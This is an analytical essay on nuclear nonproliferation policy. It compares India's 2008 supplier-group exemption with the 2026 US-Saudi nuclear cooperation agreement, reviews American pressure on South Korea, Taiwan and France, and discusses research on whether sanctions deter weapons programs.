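A waiver suspends the penalty for a violation but leaves the rule in place. A government can also make a formal exception, which changes the rule to permit what the partner is doing or wants to do. Once the exception takes effect, the partner is no longer violating the rule.

An exception usually lasts longer than a waiver. American presidents had to keep renewing their protection of Pakistan, and they stopped after the Soviet army left Afghanistan. An exception needs no renewal, so a later government that regrets it has to renegotiate or break the agreement. But an exception can be harder to obtain, because other governments may have to approve it in public. The 2008 decision to allow nuclear trade with India is an exception in the sense used here, because it has no expiry date and makes the trade legitimate, though diplomats often call it a "waiver".

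### India's test and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had agreed to supply in 1956. The United States provided the heavy water the reactor needed to run on natural uranium. India had promised both countries to use what they supplied for peaceful purposes. But the agreements predated the IAEA, did not provide for its inspections, and did not say whether an explosion could be peaceful.

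India defended its 1974 test as a "peaceful nuclear explosion". This was more plausible then than it sounds now, because both superpowers had experimented with nuclear explosives for digging and for releasing natural gas, and Article V of the NPT promises members the benefits of such explosions. But a device built for digging could also destroy a city, so the treaty forbids non-nuclear members from making any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose. India had not joined the treaty. Canada had warned India in 1971 that using Canadian equipment for an explosive would put their cooperation at risk, and it suspended nuclear aid after the test. In 1997, Raja Ramanna, the physicist who had led the project, said that the device had been a bomb.

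The main exporters responded by agreeing on common rules. Seven governments, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines, published in 1978, required buyers to explicitly rule out explosive uses and urged restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. In 1992 the group made most sales to non-nuclear states conditional on safeguards covering all of the buyer's nuclear material. India would not accept this while it had a weapons program, so it could buy very little. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the group decides by consensus.

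### The exemption of 2008

In July 2005, President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that Washington would try to change American law and the group's rules so that India could buy reactors and fuel. The Bush administration saw India as a future counterweight to China. In their statement, the two leaders called India "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology" rather than a nuclear-weapon state.

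India made several commitments in return:

- to separate its civilian and military facilities, and put 14 of the 22 power reactors it was running or building under permanent safeguards by 2014
- to sign an Additional Protocol covering its civilian program
- to continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests
- to refrain from selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that did not have it
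- to bring its export controls into line with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines
- to support negotiations on a treaty ending the production of nuclear material for weapons.

India chose which reactors were civilian. Eight power reactors stayed outside safeguards, as did its breeder reactors and the reactors that made plutonium for its weapons.

In 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which let the president exempt a nuclear cooperation agreement with India from the usual requirement of full safeguards. The IAEA Board approved India's new safeguards agreement in August 2008. On 6 September the Nuclear Suppliers Group also granted India an exemption, after Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and several other members had held out for stricter terms. Congress approved the cooperation agreement, known as the 123 agreement, the following month.

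### Better safeguards or a reward for staying out

Supporters of the exemption said it brought more of India's nuclear industry under inspection. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, supported it partly for this reason. The deal covered 14 reactors, but six of them were imported under terms that already required safeguards, so it added eight, all built in India.

Safeguards also do less in India than in an NPT member, because they cover only the listed sites while the weapons program continues elsewhere. India's Additional Protocol does little to change this. The Arms Control Association (2026) notes that critics consider it a weak version of the standard text, which India was not obliged to adopt in full.

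Critics also argued that imported fuel would help India make bombs by freeing its own uranium for weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that India mines 100 tonnes of uranium a year and its power reactors need 95, leaving 5 for weapons. If it imports 60 tonnes for the reactors, it could use up to 65 tonnes of its own for weapons. India was short of uranium before 2008, but this does not prove that it used the extra uranium for weapons. Its arsenal has grown since then, but so has that of Pakistan, which received no exemption.

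The charge that the exemption rewarded India for staying outside the NPT is harder to answer. India got access to much the same trade as NPT members such as South Korea and Japan, but kept its weapons. Supporters could reply that India was never going to disarm, so the choice was between some safeguards and fewer. That is probably right about India, but it does not address the effect on other countries. No member left the NPT over the exemption. Pakistan asked for the same terms, and Washington refused. China then agreed to build two more power reactors in Pakistan, claiming that they were covered by a contract signed before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Coe and Vaynman's collusion model would predict such a response from a rival, though China had been helping Pakistan long before 2008.

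On balance, the exemption improved safeguards a little and gave India a large reward. Several of India's other promises, such as the test moratorium, continued policies it already had. The Bush administration had said the agreement would lead to reactor sales, but the Arms Control Association reports that no American company has sold India a reactor since.

### A route to enrichment in Saudi Arabia

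Unlike India, Saudi Arabia is an NPT member. It has no nuclear weapons and no working power reactor, and the Arms Control Association knows of no evidence that it has violated the treaty. US Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed a 123 agreement with the kingdom on 20 July 2026, and his Saudi counterpart signed it on 22 July (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*). President Trump sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August. Its text is public as House Document 119-191, but two side letters remain classified.

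The US-Saudi nuclear agreement changes American export policy. It does not make an exception to the NPT, which allows Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium under safeguards. According to *The US-Saudi nuclear deal isn't dead* (Squassoni, 2026), the United States has never transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state through its civilian nuclear cooperation.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) accepted a much stricter agreement in 2009, giving up enrichment and reprocessing on its own soil in return for being able to buy American nuclear technology. Officials called this the "gold standard", and many members of Congress wanted the same from Saudi Arabia. But it has never been the norm. Of 26 American agreements in force, only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet it (Menton 2026, *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*). The lack of an enrichment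 ban in the Saudi deal is therefore less unusual than its detailed route to enrichment.

When the agreement takes effect, the two governments begin a two-year joint study of enrichment and of conversion, the chemical step before it. After the study, uranium covered by the agreement "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing." Enrichment would at first stay below 5 percent uranium-235, but after another study it could rise to 20 percent to make fuel for some advanced reactors. The agreement does not require Washington to supply the technology, and it bars sharing certain secret information, such as centrifuge designs.

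Officials and critics describe the agreement so differently because Washington has agreed to consider an exception but kept the right to refuse it. Trump wrote that there would be "no enrichment of material", and Wright said that there was no near-term reason for enrichment in a country without a reactor. Critics reply that the text expressly creates a path to it. Menton thinks a study would struggle to justify Saudi enrichment at present, since most countries find it cheaper to buy fuel.

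A refusal may not be final, however. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study recommends against enrichment, Saudi Arabia must wait ten years before enriching alone or with another country. The public text has no such provision, so it may be in a side letter. If the report is accurate, Washington would delay a Saudi program for a decade in exchange for less say over it afterwards.

The limits of 5 and 20 percent would still allow most of the enrichment work needed to make weapons material. By the standard formula, with typical waste levels, enriching uranium to 5 percent takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90 percent, and enriching it to 20 percent takes about nine-tenths. The type of centrifuge also matters. Squassoni notes that the only American-designed centrifuges now operating in the United States each do about 350 units of this work, while the Iranian machines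 that most worry American officials do 8 to 10. Making enough weapons-grade material for one bomb from natural uranium takes roughly 5,400 units. If the centrifuge figures are annual, about 15 of the American machines could do it in a year, compared with some 600 of the Iranian ones. It is not yet clear which technology Saudi Arabia would get.

Supporters of enrichment on Saudi soil have suggested a "black box" plant that Americans would run and Saudis could not examine. A partial precedent is Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company that keeps its centrifuge designs from the people who operate its plants, including one in the United States. But Squassoni says nobody has tried this in a country that did not already understand centrifuges. Saudi regulators might need some of the secret information to judge whether the plant was safe. And secrecy would not stop a future Saudi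 government from seizing the plant, a danger the Arms Control Association also raises.

### Inspections limited to joint projects

The Saudi agreement makes an exception on inspections, whatever happens with enrichment. The United States has required the Additional Protocol in its nuclear agreements since the George W. Bush administration. Among its current partners, only Argentina and Brazil lack one, and they have their own regional inspection system. Saudi Arabia refused to adopt the protocol. A 2019 law discourages agreements without it but lets the president proceed if he sends Congress a report justifying the omission. The Trump administration sent that report in November 2025, which opened the way to an exception lasting 30 years.

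Instead of the protocol, the two governments negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement for the IAEA to carry out. The agency's Board must approve it before any joint nuclear work begins. Saudi Arabia would have to describe the buildings where it cooperates with the United States and give the IAEA a ten-year plan for its fuel-cycle work. Inspectors could visit these "covered sites" with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they were already there, and take environmental samples. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, called these "added layers of very stringent verification".

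These measures are useful, but they apply mainly to the places where cheating is least likely. A state that wanted to enrich uranium secretly would probably not do so at a site it shared with American companies. If a visit to a covered site leaves a question unanswered, the text requires the governments to consult the IAEA, but apparently not to let inspectors visit other sites. Saudi Arabia's ordinary safeguards agreement lets the IAEA request a special inspection, but the agency has rarely used this power, and North Korea refused such a request in 1993. The bilateral agreement would not cover an experiment like South Korea's laser enrichment, which was revealed through that country's Additional Protocol, if it took place at a Saudi laboratory outside the joint program.

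The exception may also conflict with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules. Under guidelines in place since 2011, members should export enrichment technology only to states that have an Additional Protocol or, "pending this", other safeguards approved by the IAEA Board. "Pending" suggests that the state is on its way to adopting the protocol, which Saudi Arabia has refused to do, though Washington could argue that the bilateral agreement qualifies. The administration's unclassified proliferation assessment does not discuss the possible conflict, according to the Arms Control Association.

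That assessment also deals only briefly with Saudi intentions. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible". The assessment calls such remarks "concerning" but weighs them against the kingdom's repeated support for the NPT. It acknowledges that Saudi Arabia lacks comprehensive export controls. According to the Cato Institute (2026), which opposes the agreement, a US intelligence assessment in September 2026 concluded that Saudi Arabia had not ruled out nuclear weapons.

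### The case for an American presence

Supporters reply that Saudi Arabia will build reactors anyway, and that American suppliers bring nonproliferation conditions. Jennifer Gordon makes this argument in the Atlantic Council's *Experts react* and calls the agreement a victory for the nonproliferation system. If Russia or China built the reactors, Washington would have no staff on site and no right to veto what the kingdom did with the fuel. JINSA's *Trump Risks Aiding and Abetting a Nuclear Arms Race* summarises the physicist David Albright's view that American cooperation might be better than a Saudi program with Pakistani help.

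This argument is fairly strong for reactors. Menton agrees that other suppliers would like the business and have historically asked for fewer assurances. Saudi Arabia had already sought bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies for its first two reactors.

The supporters' case is weaker for enrichment. There is no public evidence that Moscow or Beijing ever offered Saudi Arabia enrichment technology, according to FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026). Russia's state nuclear company prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel, so it has a commercial reason not to help customers make their own. If Washington breaks its rule first, its rivals may feel pressure to match the offer. Supporters would have a better case if they could show that Saudi Arabia had a real alternative source of enrichment. Pakistan,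 which Albright worries about, is the most plausible candidate.

The promised influence also depends on Saudi Arabia buying American reactors. The kingdom agreed to work with "qualified suppliers", but that term covers any company both governments accept. One side letter reportedly contains stronger promises of exclusivity, but Squassoni doubts Washington could enforce them and cites India, which turned to other suppliers, including France. She thinks enrichment would give the Saudis a powerful reason to buy American, so the exception may be one of the concessions needed to gain the influence it is supposed to provide.

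A partner can also gain influence over the United States. The Cato Institute argues that Riyadh could threaten further nuclear advances to extract concessions, and that Washington would feel obliged to defend a program in which it had invested so much. American sanctions would be a weak response. Squassoni estimates, for example, that if the kingdom imported reprocessing technology, the aid cut-off required by law would cost it only about $5 million.

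### Normalisation with Israel

On 23 July, the day after the signing became public, Trump wrote that the agreement was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel in 2020. The agreement's text contains no such condition, and Trump sent it to Congress a month later without adding one. White House officials still say that cooperation will go ahead only if the kingdom joins, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). Saudi Arabia has insisted on a path to a Palestinian state before it joins.

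The Biden administration had also linked nuclear cooperation to Saudi recognition of Israel, as part of a larger package. Daniel Shapiro, a former US ambassador to Israel, told the Atlantic Council that separating the two used up a valuable incentive. Trump could still try to restore the link by withholding exports, since a 123 agreement permits trade but doesn't require it. Washington is publicly using whatever leverage it has left to seek recognition of Israel rather than the Additional Protocol, though recognition would not let inspectors into undeclared sites.

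### Approval by default

As of 4 December 2026, the agreement had not entered into force. It was due to take effect after 14 December unless both chambers of Congress voted to stop it, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026). Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey had introduced a resolution of disapproval in October, and congressional aides expected a close Senate vote. Trump could veto the resolution, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber.

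India's exemption required more approval than the Saudi agreement does. Because India did not accept full safeguards, its agreement failed one of the nine conditions in the Atomic Energy Act and needed a vote of approval in Congress. The Additional Protocol is not among those conditions, so an agreement without it takes effect if Congress does nothing. India also needed the consent of every member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, while the Saudi agreement can take effect without any consultation with the group.

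Other governments could cite the Saudi terms to seek looser rules for themselves. The UAE's agreement lets it seek a revision if Washington gives another country in the region better terms, so the strictest American agreement could be the first to loosen. South Korea is already negotiating with Washington over its own enrichment program, which would not use American technology. Iran, which has long objected to restrictions that other NPT members do not face, can now ask why it should accept the Additional Protocol when Saudi Arabia does not have to. If the joint study rejects Saudi enrichment, these governments will have a weaker precedent to cite, but Saudi Arabia will still not have to accept the Additional Protocol.

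## Pressure that makes a partner give way

Two partners gave up weapons work after the United States threatened them, even though waivers and exceptions make American pressure look weak. South Korea cancelled the purchase of a French reprocessing plant in January 1976. Taiwan agreed to stop its plutonium work in 1977, resumed it in secret, and had to stop again in 1988. Both needed American protection and reactor fuel or finance that they could not easily get elsewhere, whereas France, which built nuclear weapons, needed much less.

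### The tools

An enforcer has eight main tools. Two of them, security guarantees and civilian technology, are rewards, but once the partner relies on either, the enforcer can threaten to withdraw it.

| Tool | Who decides | Cost to the enforcer | A use with a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of supplies | Exporting governments, through licences and contract terms | Lost sales, which a rival supplier may pick up | South Korea, 1975–76: Canada attached conditions to a reactor sale |
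| Cuts in aid or loans | The president and Congress; the boards of lending banks | Less cooperation from the partner | Pakistan, 1979 and 1990 |
| Threats to withdraw troops | The president, within limits set by Congress | A weaker defence against a shared enemy, and an ally with more reason to want a bomb | West Germany, 1960s |
| Security guarantees | The president, plus the Senate for a treaty | Forces to maintain, and the risk of being drawn into a war | South Korea, 2023: closer consultation on nuclear planning |
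| Civilian technology | Exporting governments and their companies | Skills that could later help a weapons program | South Korea, 1976: cooperation on nuclear research |
| Public exposure | The president and intelligence agencies | Lost sources, an embarrassed partner and alarmed neighbours | Taiwan, 1976: press reports of secret reprocessing |
| Sanctions | Congress, the president or the UN Security Council | Lost trade, and customers who look for other suppliers | Pakistan, 1998 |
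| Force | Heads of government; the Security Council can authorise it | War, and almost certainly the end of the partnership | No known attack. In 1969 Soviet officials sounded out Washington about striking China, still an ally on paper |

Governments usually combine these tools. In South Korea's case Washington used most of them except force, and it began before the plant existed.

### South Korea's French reprocessing plant

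President Park Chung-hee began a secret weapons program, known as Project 890, in the early 1970s. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) traces it largely to Nixon's 1970 decision to withdraw a division of 20,000 soldiers from the American force of 63,000 in South Korea. Park feared that the United States would abandon South Korea if wider American interests required it. *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Han, 2020) gives the same motive.

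In July 1974 the American embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that senior defence planners wanted the ability to make nuclear weapons. By November the evidence was better. A report for Secretary of State Kissinger said that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered bombs to be ready by 1977, and that South Korea was negotiating to buy a reprocessing plant from France. An intelligence study in January 1975 concluded that the country could have nuclear weapons and missiles within ten years. Washington therefore had time to act, which it would not have with Pakistan a decade later.

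American officials went to the other suppliers before confronting Park. Canada hoped to sell South Korea a type of power reactor from which fuel is relatively easy to divert. It was also embarrassed by its part in India's 1974 test. The Canadians made the sale conditional on South Korea's ratifying the NPT, which it did in April 1975, and insisted on a say over any reprocessing of the reactors' fuel. France had signed its deal before the Indian test and was having second thoughts. Its representative on the IAEA Board told the Americans that there "wasn't much money in reprocessing sales". He said France would not object if South Korea cancelled, provided the French company recovered its termination costs.

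The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, had recommended a "direct, early, and firm" approach, but South Korea at first refused. In September 1975 the acting foreign minister, Lho Shing-yong, told Sneider that the plant was for study and research, and that Japan was doing the same thing without having ratified the NPT. The comparison was awkward for Washington, which was asking one ally to give up something it allowed another. In October South Korea's ambassador argued that the plant was too small to make weapons material. Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, replied that in a year of continuous operation it could produce 20 kg of plutonium, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. The South Korean ambassador called this point "devastating" and conceded that his government might have to cancel if Washington insisted.

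In December, Washington insisted that South Korea give up the French plant. Sneider warned South Korean officials that they were risking American reactor technology and finance, including an Export-Import Bank loan for a second power reactor at Kori, as well as the wider political and security partnership. South Korea gave up the plant the next month, still denying any military aim, according to the National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear, Part II* (2017). In return it got a program of nuclear research with the United States.

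The weapons program continued for most of another year. Park suspended it in December 1976, again under heavy American pressure, according to a CIA report summarised in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. That spring Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, had warned that Washington would review its whole relationship with South Korea if Park went ahead. The institutes that had worked on weapons and missiles survived until 1982, when Park's successor, Chun Doo-hwan, closed them. In the same year researchers in Seoul carried out the small plutonium experiment that inspectors later uncovered. American pressure kept South Korea from getting a plant that could supply a weapons program, but it did not end all interest in the technology.

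Historians know much more about what the Americans threatened than about why Park gave way. He was assassinated in 1979, and records of his nuclear decisions may not exist. The loan, the Canadian reactors and the alliance were all at risk together, so nobody can say which mattered most. But the timing suggests that general disapproval was not enough, because South Korea held out through the autumn and cancelled only after Sneider had named what it stood to lose.

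Threatening the alliance was also dangerous, because fear of losing American protection had led Park to start the program. The threat could work only if he believed that giving up the plant would keep the Americans in Korea. President Carter nearly undermined that belief when he took office in 1977 intending to withdraw the remaining American ground troops, whatever Park did about nuclear weapons. An ally that expects to lose its protection anyway has a reason to arm and less to lose by doing so. Carter later shelved the withdrawal plan.

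### Taiwan stops twice

Taiwan's government began planning for nuclear weapons after China's first test in 1964. It bought a research reactor from Canada, similar to the one India used, and it tried to buy a reprocessing plant in Western Europe. Washington objected to a West German sale, which fell through in 1973. Taiwan then built its own small laboratories, where it could handle and separate plutonium.

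The United States confronted Taiwan in 1976, after inspectors had raised questions about the island's fuel and an American newspaper, citing US intelligence, had reported that it was secretly reprocessing. In September the American ambassador protested to Premier Chiang Ching-kuo, who promised in writing that Taiwan would not develop nuclear weapons or do any work related to reprocessing. American experts who visited the following January were not satisfied. In the spring of 1977 the United States threatened to end nuclear cooperation unless Taiwan closed the reprocessing laboratories, shut down the research reactor until the two sides had agreed on its future, and dropped research with mainly military uses.

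Taiwan could not have replaced that cooperation. American companies were building its nuclear power stations, which needed American fuel, and few countries still had diplomatic relations with the island after Beijing took over its UN seat in 1971. Taiwan also depended on the United States for arms. It accepted the demands, and Washington later let the reactor restart under closer supervision.

But the same isolation gave Taiwan a reason to keep the option of building a bomb. The United States recognised the government in Beijing in 1979 and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan a year later. In the 1980s Taiwanese scientists secretly resumed work that would have shortened the time needed to build a weapon. Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the nuclear research institute, was reporting on them to the CIA. He fled to the United States in January 1988 with evidence that Taiwan could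 not easily explain away.

Chiang, by then president, died within days of Chang's departure. American officials gave Chiang's successor, Lee Teng-hui, only a short time to agree to dismantle the program. Taiwan permanently shut down the research reactor and took apart a new plutonium facility. The Americans do not seem to have needed many penalties, since Lee had just taken office and his government depended heavily on American arms.

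Taiwan's relapse shows that a promise made under pressure may last only as long as the enforcer can check it. In the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, Julia Macdonald suggests that Taiwan might have carried on, even if it believed the American threats, because it thought it could hide the work or feared that Washington would abandon it whether or not it complied. Detecting hidden work requires better intelligence, which Chang provided. Fear of abandonment calls for reassurance, but Washington could not easily offer Taiwan much of that while moving closer to China.

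### Why France did not give way

American pressure on France was light before its first nuclear test in February 1960, and several officials in Eisenhower's administration were willing to see certain allies get nuclear weapons. The pressure grew under Kennedy, who first tried to get France to give up its weapons, then offered it missiles for its nuclear force if it joined the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet that could not fire its nuclear missiles without American consent. President Charles de Gaulle refused. The Johnson administration restricted exports that would help the French arsenal, including advanced computers, but France still tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968.

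By the time the United States became strict about nonproliferation, France already had nuclear weapons. It had its own scientists, reactors and uranium, and it no longer relied on American economic aid. American pressure over the Suez invasion of 1956 had also convinced many French leaders that depending on the United States was dangerous.

Washington also could not easily threaten to leave France undefended. American forces were in West Germany, between France and the Soviet army, and would protect France as long as they protected the Germans. De Gaulle relied on this when he took France out of NATO's military command in 1966 and told American troops to leave.

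Coe argues that rewards are the mirror image of sanctions and should work when they are valuable and depend on the partner's behaviour. In Coe's view, they failed with France because France expected to get them anyway. Nicholas Miller replies that he never claimed sanctions were always better, and that bigger rewards, such as a formal alliance, might have worked on Pakistan. Later events support Coe's view. Miller says the United States did not help nuclear-armed allies develop their arsenals after 1964, but in the 1970s the Nixon and Ford administrations secretly helped France with its missiles and warheads, even though France had kept its bomb.

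### Miller's test of the threat of sanctions

Three cases are too few to show whether dependence matters in general. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, tested the idea on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. He argued that leaders consider the likely penalties before starting a weapons program, and that those with a lot to lose will not start one as long as they believe Washington would impose the penalties.

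Miller's measures of dependence in his later book are trade with the United States, American economic and military aid, and American troops in the country. He dates the credible threat to the laws that Congress began passing in 1976. If he is right, dependence should have restrained states much more after that date than before. A simple version of the test is:

log-odds of seeking a weapon = α + βD + γT + δ(D × T)

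Here D is the state's dependence on the United States, and T is 0 up to 1976 and 1 afterwards. A one-unit rise in dependence changes the log-odds by β before the laws and by β + δ afterwards. Miller's theory predicts that δ is negative. If interest in nuclear weapons had simply declined worldwide after 1976, γ would be negative but δ could be zero, because the decline would affect dependent and independent states alike.

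The results fit the theory. Dependence on the United States significantly reduced the odds that a state would pursue nuclear weapons after 1976, but not before. The pattern held when Miller accounted for which states had ratified the NPT.

Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, according to Brown University's Nicholas Miller, including close American partners such as South Korea and Taiwan. After 1980 only Iran and Iraq did so, and neither depended much on the United States. The count varies because researchers date the programs differently. Some put the start of North Korea's around 1980, but North Korea was not an American partner either, so including it would not weaken the pattern.

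Sanctions did much worse against programs already under way. Miller counts 3 successes in 22 cases, about 14 percent, and the failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982 and Pakistan in 1977–78. A government that starts a program despite a credible threat has probably decided that it can bear the penalty, so imposing it changes little.

Miller allows for two exceptions. A state may have thought sanctions unlikely when it started, as South Korea and Taiwan probably did before the laws existed. Or the sanctions may be heavier than it expected, for example because other countries join in. He explains Iraq's retreat and Iran's temporary one this way. Matthew Fuhrmann compares this to share prices, which move little when a central bank changes interest rates as investors expected, but sharply when the change surprises them.

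South Korea's case supports the point about surprise but provides little evidence about the laws. South Korea cancelled the French plant in January 1976, months before Congress passed the Symington amendment, because an ambassador's direct threat was credible enough without a statute.

### The selection effect

Suppose 20 states are tempted to build a nuclear weapon. Seventeen depend so heavily on the United States that the threat of sanctions deters them from starting. The other three depend on it very little and go ahead. The United States then imposes sanctions on all three, but they continue.

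Of the 20 tempted states, 17 gave up the idea without being sanctioned. The threat of sanctions was enough to deter the vulnerable states, so Washington imposed them only on the three most stubborn, and none of those gave way. A researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions will therefore count three failures and miss the 17 cases in which the threat worked. Political scientists call this a selection effect, because the cases researchers can observe are not a fair sample of all the cases in which the threat mattered.

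The example also shows how easy it is to overstate the effect of sanctions. Nobody can directly count the states that were tempted and held back. If 12 of the 17 would have dropped the idea anyway because of its cost or fear of their neighbours, the threat stopped only 5 of the 8 states that would otherwise have gone ahead. If all 17 would have dropped it anyway, the threat did nothing. The researcher would see the same three failures in both cases, so repeated failure doesn't show whether the threat works. Miller's comparison of dependent and independent states, before and after the laws, therefore matters more than the success rate of the sanctions themselves.

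The selection effect also matters when a government is deciding whether to punish a partner that is already building a bomb. Punishment may be worthwhile even though it will probably fail to stop the partner, because most of its value may lie in R, the benefit of discouraging other states. An enforcer that spares the partner avoids a fight it would probably lose, but gives every other dependent state a reason to doubt the threat. The 14 percent success rate also probably understates the chance of success against a heavily dependent ally, because it comes partly from states with little to lose.

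### Other explanations for the decline

Several of Miller's reviewers suggest that other changes in the 1970s could explain why fewer states started weapons programs. Macdonald points to controls on supply. The Nuclear Suppliers Group took shape just before the American laws, and a government that cannot buy a reprocessing plant may never start a weapons program, even if it has little fear of sanctions.

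Miller doubts that these controls explain the pattern. He notes that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a weapons program since the late 1970s, while several others have. The Soviet Union, Japan and the main European exporters all belonged to the suppliers' group, so he asks why its rules would restrain only America's friends. One possible reason is that those friends bought most of their equipment from Western companies, while other states could turn to China or to smugglers such as A.Q. Khan. But that does not explain Japan or West Germany, which had advanced nuclear industries and could have started a program without buying a plant from anyone.

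Jayita Sarkar, another reviewer, argues that supply controls worked less well than Miller claims, because Washington had great trouble controlling its allies' exports in the 1970s and 1980s. Miller concedes that European allies supplied enrichment or reprocessing technology to seven countries before 1980, including Pakistan, Iraq and Taiwan. He finds no clear case of a European government approving such a transfer afterwards. This might show that American pressure on suppliers eventually worked, in which case supply controls and sanctions are hard to tell apart. In South Korea, Washington used both in the same campaign. Without French and Canadian help, Sneider would have had to rely entirely on threats against an ally that could still buy the plant.

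Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union's collusion with Washington. He does not dispute that American sanctions worked, but Soviet restraint could have made them more effective by leaving a state under pressure with no other patron. However, collusion explains the timing poorly, because the superpowers had agreed on the NPT by 1968, yet Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programs between 1970 and 1976.

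Miller uses the same four programs to argue that the NPT alone was not enough. Fuhrmann worries that the treaty and the American laws came so close together that researchers may confuse their effects in statistical analysis. West Germany and South Korea both ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976, so the treaty gained some of its most important members just as Congress began to act. Miller agrees that the two are hard to separate, but he also points out that Washington did much of the work of getting states to join.

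Miller also infers what leaders were thinking mostly from what they did, which is a weakness because a leader may comply for domestic reasons, or believe a threat and defy it. Miller accepts this criticism too, and blames the shortage of declassified records outside the United States. His study makes a good case that dependence and credible threats discouraged weapons programs, but it cannot show how much of the decline they caused.

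### Threats and reassurance

Despite their dependence on the United States, 12 of the 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, according to Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015). Several of them had American troops and nuclear weapons on their soil. Gerzhoy argues that an ally in a dangerous region will want its own weapons as well as a security guarantee, because it can never be sure the guarantee will last. Many scholars had assumed that a strong enough guarantee would remove an ally's need for a bomb.

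Gerzhoy therefore argues that the protector must threaten to withdraw its military protection if the ally keeps pursuing nuclear weapons, and promise to maintain or increase that protection if it stops. The threat works only if the ally depends heavily on the protector for its defence. His main case is West Germany between 1954 and 1969. The country had a formal guarantee and hosted hundreds of thousands of American soldiers, and its own troops had physical access to American nuclear weapons under NATO arrangements. Its leaders were still interested in a bomb, and Gerzhoy argues that they backed away only after the United States combined pressure with assurances. West Germany signed the NPT in 1969.

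Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, finds Gerzhoy's case convincing but asks how much reassurance is enough. Gerzhoy stresses troops and consultation on strategy, yet West Germany's leaders again showed interest in nuclear weapons when the Johnson administration dropped the Multilateral Force, which would have given their country a share in a nuclear fleet. Miller also asks why an ally would start a program if it could foresee being threatened. He answers that Washington had no reputation for strictness until the 1970s.

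Alexander Lanoszka disagrees about the threats. In *Atomic Assurance*, which covers Japan as well as West Germany and South Korea, he thinks American coercion mattered less than people assume and that an ally's economic or technological reliance on its protector did more to halt programs. HCSS's *Paul van Hooft contributes to H-Diplo roundtable on Alexander Lanoszka's Atomic Assurance* lists the book's main claims. South Korea could support either side, because Sneider threatened both the reactor loan and the alliance in the same conversations. The disagreement matters in practice because a protector can delay a loan without encouraging an enemy to attack.

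Miller described the conditions for successful pressure in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for an American think tank. The state must believe the threat, the penalty must outweigh the benefits of a bomb, and the state must expect to escape the penalty if it holds back. These conditions fit in one inequality. Let B be the value the partner puts on having the bomb, and L what it would lose if the enforcer withdrew its support, after allowing for whatever it could replace from elsewhere. Let s be the chance of losing that support if it continues the program, and a the chance of losing it even if it stops. Continuing is worth B − sL and stopping is worth −aL, so the partner will stop when:

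(s − a)L > B

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the support is worth 100 to the partner and the bomb is worth 40. The partner sees a 70 percent chance of losing the support if it continues and a 10 percent chance of losing it even if it stops. The left side is then 60, so the partner stops. If it instead sees a 40 percent chance of losing the support even after stopping, the left side falls to 30 and it continues, although the threat is as credible and as severe as before.

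This helps explain the different outcomes. South Korea had a large L and, after December 1975, good reason to think s was high. France had a small L. Pakistan in the 1980s had a large L, but it could see from repeated waivers that s was low. Taiwan gave way because L was enormous, but its high a helps explain why it tried again. Early pressure also helps. A finished weapon can replace some of the protector's help, which reduces L, and a government finds a program harder to give up after spending years on it.

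### Whether American leverage is wearing out

In the CNAS commentary, Miller argues that Washington made its threats credible in the 1970s but has since created a new problem by failing to reward restraint. In the inequality, *a* has risen. Iraq dismantled its weapons programs after the 1991 war but remained under severe sanctions until the United States invaded in 2003. Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, gave up his program in return for sanctions relief, and eight years later NATO bombing helped overthrow him. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions, although Iran was complying.

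North Korea is a less clear example. Washington was slow to deliver the benefits promised in a 1994 agreement, but North Korea also started a secret enrichment program. All four states were also adversaries. A treaty ally would probably learn more from how Washington treats other allies. For an ally, the comparable danger is a president who questions the alliance whether or not the ally has a nuclear program.

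Miller's remedies include faster sanctions relief and more consultation with Congress, so that the next president is less likely to break a deal. He also suggests putting nuclear restraint ahead of other disputes instead of withholding relief until a country changes its behaviour on every issue.

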